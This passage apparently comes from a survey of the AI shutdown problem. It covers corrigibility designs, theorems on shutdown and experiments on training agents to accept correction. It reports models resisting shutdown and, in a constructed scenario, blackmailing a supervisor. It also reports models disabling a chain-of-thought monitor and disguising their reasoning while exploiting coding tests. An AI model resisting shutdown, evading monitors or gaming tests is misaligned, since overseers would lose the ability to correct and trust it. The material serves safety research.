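Training examples are scarce. If one answer in a hundred is erased, the oracle needs a hundred questions for each training example. The method works only for questions that an automatic system can score. If the question is whether a medical treatment will work, people have to test it even when they haven't seen the oracle's answer. They also must not ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first oracle would then predict a world in which people read the second oracle's answer.

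Everitt and colleagues represent the counterfactual oracle as a twin network, as they do their agent with a counterfactual reward function. Holtman proposes a version in which answers are erased only in the planning world. People can then read every answer, but the learned model has to predict what happens when nobody reads the answer, using data that contains no such cases.

### Approval in language-model training

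Myopic approval is one of the ideas that have since reached the training of language models. *MONA* (2025), whose name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", divides the reward for each step into two parts:

reward for the step = immediate reward + approval.

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Training reinforces each step only for its own reward, without passing back credit from later steps.

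Suppose a model writes a set of tests and then a program that has to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the tests with the reward the program receives later, so the model can learn to write tests that are easy to cheat. With *MONA*, the tests are credited only with their immediate reward and the overseer's estimate of their value. The model gets no extra credit for a weakness the overseer doesn't notice, even if the program later benefits from it. The drawback is that the model also gets no credit for a good step whose purpose the overseer doesn't understand.

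The agents in REALab showed that a myopic agent can still corrupt the rating of its current step. A language model that can flatter or mislead its overseer within one step would have a similar opportunity. Decoupling helps only if the corruption affects all ratings equally, and a misleading argument for one particular action doesn't affect them equally.

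## When accepting correction is not enough for safety

A language model that misleads its overseer within a single step may still be perfectly obedient. It would stop if told to, but the misled overseer sees no reason to tell it to stop. People want a correctable agent not only to accept correction but also to help them correct it well, and to do no harm whether or not they correct it.

Suppose an agent runs a town's waterworks. There is an 80 per cent chance that the plant is sound, in which case letting the agent run it is worth 10. Otherwise a filter has failed, and letting the agent carry on is worth −60. If the operator switches the agent off, people run the plant by hand, which is worth 0. The agent can lack any one of these properties and still have the other two:

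| Missing property | What happens if the filter has failed | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| None | The operator stops the agent, and people take over | 8 |
| Not resisting | The operator orders a stop, and the agent carries on | −4 |
| Helping people to correct it well | The agent would stop, but its reports leave out the filter, so nobody asks | −4 |
| Doing no harm | The agent has removed the manual controls, so stopping it would cost 100, and the operator leaves it running | −4 |

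In the last row, the agent obeys every order and hides nothing. The operator keeps it running because −60 is better than −100.

### Shutdown instructability

Carey and Everitt, in *Human Control*, give a formal version of these properties. In their model, the agent acts, a human requests shutdown or doesn't, and the agent acts again. Let U be the human's utility, with 0 as a neutral level. The agent is "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

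- Obedience: P(shutdown | do(request)) = 1.
- Vigilance: the human requests shutdown whenever, given what they know, E[U] is lower than E[U if the agent shuts down].
- Caution: E[U if the agent shuts down] ≥ 0.

"Shutdown" covers the agent and any subagents it has created. The notation do(request) means we suppose that a request arrives, whatever the agent has done to prevent it. An agent that would ignore a request is therefore disobedient even if it has ensured that nobody makes one. A weaker version of the definition counts only requests that actually occur.

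Carey and Everitt prove that the three conditions guarantee an expected utility of at least 0. Whenever shutdown is the better option, a vigilant human asks for it and an obedient agent shuts down. Otherwise, letting the agent continue is at least as good as shutting it down. Expected utility is therefore at least as high as it would be under shutdown, and caution guarantees that shutdown has an expected utility of at least 0.

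The guarantee applies to an agent paired with a particular human, so the same waterworks agent could be instructable with an attentive operator but not with one who skims its reports. The conditions also allow some manipulation. An agent might cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, and a vigilant human wouldn't have to stop it, because letting it continue would do more good than harm.

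One alternative is a "shutdown aligned" agent, Carey and Everitt's term for an agent that shuts down whenever it should, whether or not anybody asks. Their example is a chatbot that manipulates its user into making the wrong request and then does the opposite of what the user says. The chatbot stops whenever it should, but if the user comes to care only about being obeyed, its policy is worth −1, while shutdown would be worth 0.

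This suggests testing control by asking whether the agent would still do at least as well as shutdown if people changed their minds. Carey and Everitt prove that a policy passes this test for every change that leaves the human vigilant if and only if the policy is obedient and ensures vigilance. The policy need not be cautious to pass. The waterworks agent that removed the manual controls passes, because keeping it running is always better than losing the water supply.

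### How indifference methods fare

Utility indifference, the method of the 2015 paper, produces an agent that is instructable in the weaker sense if four assumptions hold:

- An agent that plans as if nobody will request shutdown leaves the human vigilant.
- Whatever that agent does first, it can still obey afterwards.
- Every policy leaves some chance of a request and some chance of none.
- Shutdown is harmless under every policy.

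Apart from the one about probabilities, these assumptions supply much of what the designers wanted the method to achieve. Causal indifference, which Taylor proposed in 2016, needs less. The agent maximises

E[R_N | do(no request)] + E[R_S | do(request)],

where R_N is the normal reward and R_S the reward for shutting down. It prepares for both cases but ignores its own influence on which one occurs. The agent that wrote software for a building site would value the stoppable version at 99.9 + 0 = 99.9 and the unstoppable one at 100 − 1,000 = −900. It would therefore write the version that stops on command, unlike the 2015 agent.

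Neither method ensures vigilance. In Carey and Everitt's counterexample, an operator is equally likely to want shutdown or not, and the AI gets a small extra reward for manipulating the operator, whether or not the request changes. Both kinds of agent therefore manipulate the operator, who may, as a side effect, fail to request shutdown when they want it. The expected utility is −1/4, which is worse than shutdown.

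Carey and Everitt also propose an algorithm that maximises reward subject to all three conditions. It works by definition, but vigilance and caution depend on the human's true utility function. Designers who knew that function could have the agent maximise it. Without that knowledge, designers would probably have to settle for substitutes, such as AI advisers that debate a plan, or penalties for irreversible effects. Hudson claims only obedience for the corrigibility transformation, and leaves vigilance and caution to depend on the goal that designers put into it.

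### Thornley's three theorems

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asks which preferences lead an agent to interfere with its button. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, and a lottery assigns probabilities to trajectories. The theorems rest on these conditions:

| Condition | What it requires of the agent | Theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | Its preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what else it could choose | 1, 2, 3 |
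| Transitivity | If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z | 1, 2, 3 |
| Backward Induction | It predicts what it will choose or get at the next step, and evaluates its present actions accordingly | 1 |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | It doesn't care, in itself, whether it has tried to influence the button | 1 |
| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | It doesn't care if probability moves between lotteries it is indifferent between | 1 |
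| Better Chances | It prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X and a lower chance of Y | 1 |
| Completeness | For any two lotteries, it prefers one or is indifferent | 2, 3 |
| Pareto Indifference | It is indifferent between trajectories with the same achievements at each step and the same time of shutdown | 3 |
| Patience | It will give up some achievement now for enough of it later | 3 |

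The First Theorem concerns an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, make a press less likely, or make a press more likely, with no other effects. The agent will reliably try to prevent the press if it prefers to keep running, and will try to cause the press if it prefers shutdown.

An agent with no preference either way would escape this result, but the Second Theorem shows that a useful agent can rarely lack a preference. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers facts. Each trajectory is either short or long and yields between zero and five facts, and the agent prefers more facts to fewer when the trajectories are the same length. If it is indifferent between a short trajectory with three facts and a long one with two, it must prefer a short one with four to that same long one. Of the 36 possible pairs of a short and a long trajectory, it can lack a preference in at most six.

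The Third Theorem adds that a patient agent will pay to influence the button. Suppose the agent would rather discover 101 facts at step 2 than 50 at step 1. It also doesn't mind whether shutdown comes directly after step 1 or after an empty step 2. It then prefers

0 facts, 101 facts, shutdown

to

50 facts, shutdown.

The agent will give up 50 facts at step 1 to prevent a shutdown at step 2. An agent with no patience would not do this, but Thornley expects such an agent to be of little use.

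### Which conditions the designs deny

Thornley's theorems give conditions that together lead an agent to interfere with its shutdown button. An agent that reliably leaves the button alone must therefore violate at least one of them, and Thornley offers the theorems as a guide to which conditions designers might try to relax.

Indifference methods violate Option Set Independence, as Thornley notes of Armstrong's correcting term. This condition requires that an agent's preference between two outcomes not depend on what other options it has. An agent with a corrective reward values shutdown at whatever reward it could have received by continuing. If it could have received 10, it prefers a sure 50 to shutdown, but if it could have received 100, it prefers shutdown.

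TI-ignoring agents and Holtman's interlock agent violate Backward Induction, because they plan as if a correction would change nothing. Thornley doubts that an agent could be useful without thinking even one step ahead. These agents partly answer that doubt, because they plan far ahead for everything except the correction. Hudson's transformed agent gives up Patience but stays useful because its immediate reward includes a long-term forecast.

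An agent with a counterfactual reward function can satisfy all of the First Theorem's conditions. Suppose the domestic robot is carrying the wool jumper to the dryer, and its owner reaches for a stop button that the owner would never have pressed if the robot had stayed in its dock. The robot's reward function ranks continuing above stopping. The robot will therefore prevent the press if it can, because it can't ignore being switched off the way it can ignore a change to its implemented reward function.

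Designers could also train an agent to dislike interfering with its shutdown button, which would violate Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation. Thornley doubts that they could confirm that the dislike was general or strong enough. An agent trained not to block the button might still build a decoy button or talk people out of pressing the real one. It might also interfere with the button despite its dislike if it had an unusually large amount to gain.

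### One reward that can be rewritten

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, derives a different impossibility result. It concerns an agent that maximises the discounted sum of a single reward in a partially observable environment with these features:

- A shutdown action leads to an inert state, where the reward is 0 forever.
- A rewiring action permanently replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as the highest ordinary reward.
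- Some states are catastrophic for people but give the agent a positive reward.

According to Proposition 1, no single reward function of this kind can satisfy all five of the 2015 shutdown desiderata in every such environment.

Suppose the highest ordinary reward is 1, the rewired reward is 3 and the discount factor is 0.9. Ordinary behaviour is then worth at most 10. The rewards from rewiring, which start at the next step, are worth 27 in total, and shutdown is worth 0. Even without the rewiring action, a catastrophic state that gives a reward of 0.1 per step is worth 1, which is more than shutdown.

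Several earlier designs fall outside these premises. A current-reward agent scores the rewired future with its present reward function, so the constant doesn't attract it. An indifference method adds compensation for shutdown, so shutdown is no longer worth 0. An agent that is uncertain about the intended reward needn't accept a catastrophic state as good just because the installed function rewards it. The proposition is a strong result about ordinary reward maximisers, but it doesn't rule out every agent that ranks its options by one number.

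### Five rewards in order of priority

Nayebi proposes replacing the single reward with five "heads", listed here from the highest priority to the lowest:

1. Deference gives +1 for waiting for the human's decision and −1 for acting without it or switching off unasked.
2. Switch access gives a penalty for changing the probability that the off switch works.
3. Truthfulness gives +1 if everything the agent tells the human is true, and −1 otherwise.
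4. Low impact gives a penalty for changing how well the agent could pursue a range of other goals.
5. Task reward measures ordinary usefulness and stays between −B and B.

The order is lexical, so no gain on a lower head can make up for a loss on a higher one. Nayebi enforces this with weights, which could be 43, 30, 22, 21 and 1 if B is 10, for example. Acting without permission instead of waiting then loses 2 × 43 = 86 on deference, while truthfulness, low impact and the task could add at most 44 + 21 + 20 = 85. Acting can't gain anything on switch access either, because in this game acting without permission means disabling the switch.

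Theorem 1 covers a single round of the partially observable off-switch game. Under every optimal policy, the agent waits for the human, leaves the switch unchanged, never lies, minimizes its impact, and only then pursues the task. This holds no matter how unreliable the human is.

If the agent has learned its rewards imperfectly, the probability of failure is at most

C × (planning error + 4 × reward error),

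where C shrinks as the gaps between the weights grow. With the weights above and the largest possible impact penalty, C is about 2.3. Errors of 0.01 in planning and in reward then allow a failure probability of up to 12 per cent. Theorem 3 extends this kind of bound to many steps and to agents that create other agents.

Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can decide whether an agent modified by an adversary will ever violate corrigibility. Such a procedure would also solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, and no procedure can do that. However, a randomised test can certify in a reasonable amount of time that an agent is safe over a fixed number of steps.

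Because the weighted sum of the five heads is itself a single number, separating the heads matters less than having one that rewards deference directly and outweighs the rest. The agent's later rewards must also be safe from rewriting. In the 2026 workshop version, Nayebi assumes that designers hardcode the heads and weights, and adds a penalty for changing them.

Some of the heads also require less than their names suggest. An agent that stays silent gets the full truthfulness score because it tells no lies. The switch-access penalty applies to increases in access as well as decreases, so the agent is penalized for repairing a broken switch, although the general 2015 requirements include such repairs.

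Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit are logically independent. An agent that always waits for approval can still do harm if its overseer approves harmful actions. To show that the five heads benefit people, Nayebi must assume vigilance and caution, as Carey and Everitt define them, so the result still depends on the overseer knowing when to refuse.

### Preferences only between trajectories of equal length

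Thornley's own proposal gives up Completeness. The agent has preferences only between trajectories of the same length. It prefers five facts to four if both trajectories last ten steps, but has no preference between five facts in ten steps and any number of facts in twenty.

Lacking a preference differs from being indifferent. If the agent were indifferent between a short and a long trajectory, adding one fact to either would make the agent prefer it. Here the extra fact doesn't create a preference, so the agent can lack a preference in all 36 of the earlier pairs and still prefer some trajectories to others of the same length. Suppose blocking the button uses up a step in which the agent could have discovered a fact. The agent then discovers one fact fewer at every possible trajectory length, so it has a reason to leave the button alone. As with the TI-ignoring agent, that reason disappears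 if blocking doesn't reduce the number of facts it discovers.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* also argues for giving up Completeness. The aim is for the agent always to have a better option than blocking a shutdown that people want or causing one that they don't.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that agents perform worse when they have preferences only between outcomes of equal length. In his example, a game lasts two steps, but the agent can extend it by three steps and collect more coins. An ordinary agent extends the game. An agent trained to be neutral between lengths chooses a length at random, then collects as many coins as it can in that time. If the short game offered 1 coin and the long one 100, the neutral agent would average 50.5 coins, while the ordinary agent would get 100.

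Thorstad compares the neutral agent's reasoning to a bad argument for not paying taxes, which is that you will be richer if you haven't paid, whether or not you go to jail. Someone who reasons this way ignores that not paying makes jail more likely, and the agent similarly ignores its influence on how long it will run. Its designers want it to ignore this when people are about to shut it down, but a robot that needs to recharge its battery to finish a job has to care about running for longer.

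Hudson raises a different objection, that such an agent treats a tiny chance of continuing after a shutdown command as if it were certain. If the command fails once in a million times, the agent may prepare for that failure as carefully as for the command working. Armstrong's AI with the detonator had a similar fault because it bet on the explosives failing.

### Shutdown when somebody has a reason to ask

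Thorstad also questions whether the problem is hard enough to justify these drawbacks. His version of the problem concerns shutdown only in specified circumstances, replaces Thornley's button with any kind of shutdown request, and drops the requirement that the agent not cause such requests. He drops that requirement because an agent that notices it is about to do great harm should be free to ask people to stop it.

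Thorstad is interested in cases where the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. He accepts that many agents would rather keep running, other things being equal, but argues that this doesn't show how they would respond to an urgent request. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something revolting than leave it, but drops it when asked.

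A request to shut down may change an agent's beliefs. Suppose the agent thinks that continuing is worth 10, with a 0.1 per cent chance of a catastrophe worth −5,000 instead. Continuing then has an expected value of about 5. If an urgent request raises that chance to 1 per cent, the expected value falls to about −40, and the agent prefers to shut down. A request may also matter directly to an agent that respects people's wishes. Such an agent can be indifferent to touching the shutdown button in general, but not after somebody has told it to stop.

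Both replies assume that the agent cares about what people care about, or at least about the catastrophe. Carey's faulty robot, with its reversed sign, would continue no matter what anyone told it. Thorstad answers that those who predict catastrophe must argue for assuming an agent this faulty. An agent that doesn't always do what people want is still far from one that would cause extinction after an emphatic warning.

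This is a fair demand of an argument that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe. It is less helpful to an engineer, who installs a stop button in case the agent's values turn out to be wrong. Thorstad's narrower problem also leaves out most failures that people will want to correct, including the one at the waterworks. The requirement he drops still guards against agents that gain from being switched off in ordinary circumstances.

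### Obeying mistaken or malicious overseers

It is hard for an overseer to stay vigilant, and even a vigilant overseer may be malicious. Thornley assumes for simplicity that all humans want the same things, but acknowledges that this is false. Carey and Everitt accept that users may make harmful requests, and say that designers must then build in constraints that reduce the users' control. They suggest that a democratic process might direct the system better, but that it too could produce inappropriate requests.

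The best argument against obedience is that an obedient agent reproduces its overseer's faults. Suppose a fraudster uses an agent to run a company's accounts, and switches it off whenever it is about to expose him. He is vigilant in the formal sense, because he requests shutdown exactly when continuing would be worse for him. The agent also counts as beneficial, because benefit is measured by his utility, U, which leaves out the people he robs. If the overseer is mistaken rather than dishonest, the agent still obeys, but the guarantee of benefit no longer holds. We expect a human accountant to refuse some orders, and replacing the accountant with an obedient agent would remove that safeguard.

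The best argument for obedience is that an agent allowed to overrule bad overseers must first identify them, using the same judgement that people may need to correct. Carey's faulty robot would conclude that its overseer was mistaken every time the overseer ordered the safe action, and from the outside its refusal would look like a justified one. Carey and Everitt's theorem about changes of mind supports this argument. It shows that if an agent might disobey some request, its disobedience would do arbitrarily great harm under some change in what people want. They add that controllable systems make it easier to hold designers and users responsible for what the systems do.

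The two sides can agree about many cases. An agent can refuse to falsify the accounts and still shut down when told to, because declining a task doesn't stop anybody from correcting it. The conflict returns when the person ordering the fraud is also allowed to change the reward function. That person can install one that rewards falsifying the accounts, and an agent that accepts every authorised correction will accept it. Designers could require several people to approve each change, which would stop a lone fraudster but not a group that controlled all the approvals. To stop such a group, an agent would need the power to reject authorised corrections, and a faulty agent could use the same power against honest overseers.

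## Whether training produces the agents these designs describe

Every design described so far specifies what the agent maximises, but developers of neural networks can't install such a specification directly. They choose a reward function and a training algorithm, and training produces a policy that earns high reward in the situations that came up in training. The policy may follow the design in those situations and depart from it in others.

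### Reward as a training signal

Policy-gradient algorithms, which adjust a policy directly, show what reward does during training. The policy has adjustable parameters w and takes action a in state s with probability π(a | s). The simplest of these algorithms, REINFORCE, makes the following change for each action the agent took:

w ← w + α × (reward that followed) × ∇ log π(a | s).

Here α is the learning rate, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction of parameter change that makes action a more likely. The more reward follows an action, the more likely that action becomes.

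The reward appears in this formula only as a multiplier. The finished policy may be just a table with entries such as "on this square, go left 98 per cent of the time", which contains no reward function and no prediction of reward. Reward has then shaped the policy without becoming its goal. A network that can plan might still learn to pursue reward if doing so worked well in training. So designers can't tell what a trained agent is pursuing from the reward function alone.

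Suppose designers train the road robot to stop whenever its supervisors ask, and in training the supervisors always ask by pressing a red button. The robot then earns the same reward whether it learns to stop when the supervisors ask or to stop when somebody presses the red button. If it has learned the second rule and a supervisor later shouts at it to stop, it carries on. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, distinguish it from reward misspecification, in which the designers reward the wrong behaviour. The robot's designers could check every reward in the training record without finding a mistake, so to spot the problem they would have to notice that the supervisors had never asked by shouting.

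### What the proofs still guarantee

The off-switch theorem, the theorem on corrective rewards, and Everitt and colleagues' claims about instrumental goals all assume an agent that picks the best action for a stated objective. They don't cover a network that has only been trained on that objective. They can apply to a system with an explicit planner, such as Holtman's, because its program searches for the best plan in the planning world. But training may still fail to produce the system's learned parts as the design describes them, such as its model of how the world responds.

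The doubt about whether training produces the agents these designs describe applies less to results about learning algorithms, because those results concern training itself. Orseau and Armstrong's proof covers the values that Q-learning converges to. But it assumes that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, so the agent never meets a new situation in which it could misgeneralise. Thornley and colleagues point out that safe interruptibility only ensures that training never rewards the agent for avoiding shutdown. The agent might still resist shutdown after deployment.

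Hudson argues that training with the corrigibility transformation would probably produce corrigible behaviour even if the policy doesn't optimise any goal, because accepting an update always earns more reward than rejecting it, and training never reinforces giving up reward to avoid an update. This is a good argument about situations like those in training, but it doesn't prove the same for new ones. Hudson also suggests that myopia may be a network's default, since long-term goals would need some training signal to develop, but acknowledges that nobody can be certain what changes inside a network.

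Many of the arguments for expecting agents to resist shutdown also describe optimal agents, which training may not produce. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), by Krakovna and Kramar, assumes only that the agent has learned some goal that fits its behaviour in training. Its proof swaps the rewards that a goal assigns to different states. Suppose an agent in a new situation can shut down or go to any of three states that it could keep revisiting, and nothing in training involved these states. One goal that fits the training assigns 5 to shutdown and 1, 2 and 3 to the other states, so the agent shuts down. Swapping the 5 with the 1, the 2 or the 3 gives three other goals that fit the training equally well, and under each of them the agent does better to avoid shutdown. With n such states, at least n times as many goals favour avoiding shutdown as favour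 accepting it.

This count becomes a probability only if training is no more likely to produce the first goal than any of the others. Designers who train an agent to accept shutdown are trying to make the first goal more likely than the others. Clark also notes that the result is analytic, not experimental, and that it assumes the agent acquires a goal consistent with its training.

### Training an agent to accept shutdown

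Hudson tested the corrigibility transformation in two gridworlds. The transformation rewards an agent as if it had refused updates and adds a bonus for accepting them. In the first gridworld, the agent gets a reward of 32 for reaching a goal, but on the way it must cross two tiles, each with a 90 per cent chance of triggering a shutdown. One tile represents the designated channel, whose requests the agent can refuse. The other represents an unauthorised interruption, which it can't refuse. Each tile has a button that disables it. The agent should disable the unauthorised tile, leave the designated one alone, and accept any request that comes through it.

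Hudson trained a neural network 64 times in each of five ways. Every network first learned from 512 demonstrations, in which the agent always refused shutdown, and then from 1,024 episodes of its own. These are the results when both tiles were active at the start:

| Training method | Runs in which the agent accepted shutdown | Runs in which it disabled the designated channel |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6% | 11% |
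| Reward of 2 for accepting shutdown | 6% | 11% |
| Reward of 128 for accepting shutdown | 9% | 11% |
| No ability to refuse | 0% | 63% |
| Corrigibility transformation | 89% | 3% |

The transformed agent's 89 per cent is close to the maximum, since the tile sends a request only 90 per cent of the time. When Hudson removed the agent's ability to refuse, it usually disabled the channel beforehand, which is the kind of workaround Soares and colleagues expected from bans and penalties.

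The agents with the large shutdown reward show that a trained policy can be far from the optimal one. If the tile didn't send a request, an optimal agent would have kept stepping back onto it until one came, because being shut down earned four times the reward of reaching the goal. The trained agents walked on to the goal instead, and they usually refused the requests they did get. A proof about the optimal policy for that reward would not have predicted either behaviour.

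In the second gridworld, the agent gets a reward for every fruit it picks, ripe or unripe. If it picks an unripe fruit under supervision, it will probably receive an update that makes it pick only ripe ones. In a version with plenty of fruit, the standard agent accepted an update in 5 per cent of episodes and the transformed agent in 98 per cent. The agent that couldn't refuse updates avoided correction by picking unripe fruit mostly where it was unsupervised, averaging more than 5 per episode there and 0.3 under supervision.

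A large reward for accepting updates worked almost as well here as the transformation, at 96 per cent. But agents trained this way often ignored a ripe fruit beside them and went looking for a supervised unripe one so that they would get the update.

The environments are small, and Hudson specified the update channel and gave the agent an explicit option to refuse updates. The method also relies on a "critic", a second output of the network that forecasts the reward the agent would get if it refused updates. A critic trained for accuracy can improve its score by steering the agent towards actions whose results are easy to predict. Hudson proposes making two critics compete so that neither can improve its score this way.

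### Describing the goal instead of training it

Hudson also tried the transformation on three language models: Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo. The models had to write code that passed a set of tests, but the only way to pass was to exploit the tests. Another model monitored their reasoning. Hudson told the three models that if this monitor detected a plan to cheat, it would shut them down before they could submit any code. The table shows averages across the three models.

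| What Hudson told the model | Planned to cheat | Disabled the monitor | Tried to disguise its reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the tests | 91.7% | 0% | 16.2% |
| Pass the tests; the monitor can be disabled | 87.0% | 73.4% | 17.3% |
| Pursue the transformed version of this goal | 92.2% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

The transformation nearly eliminated attempts to escape the monitor. It didn't reduce cheating, and wasn't meant to, since it should leave the rest of the goal unchanged. With the transformed goal, the models misbehaved openly, so the monitor could stop them.

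In this experiment, Hudson described the transformed goal in the prompt rather than training the models to have it, and the models followed it. The results show that current models can understand and follow such a goal when it is in the prompt, but not that they would keep to it under a different prompt. Hudson expects that training directly on the transformed goal would make the behaviour more robust, and leaves this for future experiments.

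### Rewarding an agent for varying how long it runs

Thornley proposes an agent with preferences only between trajectories of equal length. To make this trainable, Thornley and colleagues define preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and it lacks a preference if it would sometimes choose each. An agent with no preference between lengths therefore picks one at random.

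On their main board, a run lasts four steps, or eight if the agent presses a button that delays shutdown. The most valuable coin the agent can reach is worth 2 in a four-step run and 3 in an eight-step run. An ordinary agent learns to press the button nearly every time.

Thornley and colleagues have the agent repeat the same board many times and reduce its reward for lengths it has chosen often. In the i-th run, a coin of value c earns

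λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where N is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose its present length, k is the number of lengths available, m is the most it could collect at that length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Dividing by m makes the best short run and the best long run equally rewarding to begin with.

If λ = 0.9, there are two possible lengths, and the agent chose the long one in each of its first four runs, then choosing it again in the fifth gives an exponent of 4 − 2 = 2, which multiplies the reward by 0.81. Choosing the short one gives an exponent of 0 − 2 = −2, which multiplies the reward by about 1.23. The agent would get the most reward by alternating, but it can't do so reliably because it has no memory of earlier runs and can't tell one run from another. The best it can do is choose each length half the time. Thornley and colleagues prove that every optimal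 policy for this reward chooses the lengths equally often and collects as much as possible at each length.

They measure the two properties separately. "Neutrality" is the entropy of the agent's choice of length, which is 1 for an even choice between two lengths and 0 if the agent always chooses the same one. "Usefulness" is the fraction of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose. In the first experiments, the policy was a table of probabilities for a single board.

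Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the training to neural networks. They used two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested the agents on boards that hadn't appeared in training. In an updated version of the paper, they also fine-tuned two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on multiple-choice questions about short and long tasks.

| Agent | Usefulness, ordinary | Usefulness, new reward | Neutrality, ordinary | Neutrality, new reward |
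|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table of probabilities, one board | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| PPO, unseen boards | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| A2C, unseen boards | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-8B, unseen tasks | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, unseen tasks | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

For the language models, "ordinary" means the model before this fine-tuning.

The neural networks trained with the new reward collected less than ordinary networks on the training boards but more on unseen boards. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random kept the networks from fitting the training boards too closely.

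The usefulness score does not measure the loss that Thorstad objected to. On the main board, a perfectly neutral agent collects an average of 2.5 coins and an ordinary agent collects 3, yet both can get a usefulness score of 1. Thornley and colleagues chose this definition because maximising coins overall would require the agent to prefer longer runs.

### Whether neutral agents leave shutdown alone

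Thornley and colleagues argue that an agent that chooses at random how long to run would not also choose at random whether to resist shutdown. In training, each choice leads to a known length, but in the real world an agent can only make some lengths more or less likely. An agent that used resources to shift these odds would be like somebody who decides by tossing a coin and then pays to have the coin biased. They expect training to remove such self-defeating behaviour, but acknowledge that their argument is somewhat speculative. It also assumes that resisting shutdown always uses some resources.

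Cullen and colleagues tested this with language models. In the first version of the experiment, Llama-3.2-3B could either leave a human overseer alone or influence the overseer, which reduced oversight and raised the model's expected reward. An ordinarily trained model influenced the overseer in 91 per cent of cases, and one trained with the new reward did so in 47 per cent. This is a large drop, but a model choosing at random would influence the overseer in about 50 per cent of cases.

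The updated experiment is more informative. Each of its 500 questions offers the model a way to make an early shutdown less likely, but with a drawback. For example, suppose a run is equally likely to be short or long, and the model scores 4 if it is short and 10 if it is long, for an average of 7. By interfering, the model can raise the chance of a long run to 90 per cent, but its scores fall to 3 for a short run and 9 for a long one. An ordinary maximiser interferes because its average rises to 8.4, while a neutral agent doesn't because its score falls at both lengths.

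| Model | Average probability of interfering, before and after training | Questions on which interfering was the likeliest choice, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62% → 30% | 59% → 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% → 23% | 53% → 0% |

Both models ended well below 50 per cent, so random choice doesn't explain these results. The training questions had involved only outcomes that were certain, so the models also carried the behaviour over to a new kind of question. But a neutral agent would never accept a lower score to avoid shutdown, and these models still gave that option a probability of 23 to 30 per cent. Llama also overgeneralised, becoming less likely to influence the time of shutdown even when doing so would have improved its score at every length.

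Both models chose from labelled options in a few sentences of text. Cullen and colleagues plan to test agents that carry out long tasks on a computer. They hope that neutrality will be easier to train than good values, because it is simple and people can easily observe how long an agent runs. If neutrality is just as hard to train, it won't be much use as a backup if training in good values fails.

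### Language models that learn they will be stopped

Language models deployed today don't explicitly implement any of the planning designs. Studies of how these models react to shutdown therefore provide more evidence about whether agents will resist it than about whether the designs would prevent resistance.

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, gave models a simple task and warned them that they would be shut down before finishing. According to Thorstad, thirteen models were working through a list of maths problems when they learned that asking for the next problem would trigger the shutdown. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer further problems. When not instructed to allow the shutdown, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

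Telling the models to comply reduced the rate of shutdown resistance to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 resisted in 67 per cent of runs when told to comply even if the task was unfinished, and in 2 per cent when told that this instruction took priority over all others. In some set-ups, a model interfered with the shutdown up to 97 per cent of the time despite an explicit instruction not to.

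Thorstad recounts a more alarming experiment from Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 4, the developer's published account of the model's behaviour. The model read fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It tried to blackmail the supervisor into cancelling the shutdown. The scenario was constructed, so we can't infer from it how often the model would resist an ordinary request to stop.

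### Self-preservation, unfinished work or unclear instructions

Researchers disagree about what the maths experiment shows. BlueDot's *Shutdown Resistance Revisited*, which describes a one-week attempt to replicate the experiment, reports that researchers at Google DeepMind argued that ambiguous instructions explained the behaviour better than self-preservation did. Thorstad reports that the resistance disappeared completely when the DeepMind team told three leading models exactly how to comply, by continuing to ask for the next problem. It also disappeared when the team explained that the models were being shut down so that they could be wiped and replaced by a more capable system.

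The second result is hard to reconcile with a simple desire to survive, because a model with that desire should have resisted more when told of a permanent replacement. However, *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), the preprint of the original study, reports that resistance varied with how strongly the prompt evoked self-preservation.

Ambiguity doesn't fully explain Grok 4's results either. Its behaviour barely changed when the prompt clarified that the shutdown should go ahead even if the task was unfinished, but its resistance nearly disappeared when the prompt ranked the shutdown instruction above all others. This suggests that the model weighed the shutdown instruction against the task and gave the task more weight.

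If so, the result is closer to the original worry than the label "not self-preservation" implies, because the agent that Soares and colleagues describe can resist without wanting to survive. But that agent would keep resisting however clearly people explained what they wanted, so a model that stops resisting when somebody clearly ranks the two instructions isn't behaving like it.

Thorstad adds that the study used one task that harmed nobody, and that most of the persistent resistance came from a single model. He thinks the study gives little reason to expect resistance when the stakes are catastrophic. It is still useful evidence about everyday reliability, since a model that ignores a stop instruction in a maths exercise might also ignore one while editing somebody's files.

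### Stop requests that a model can verify

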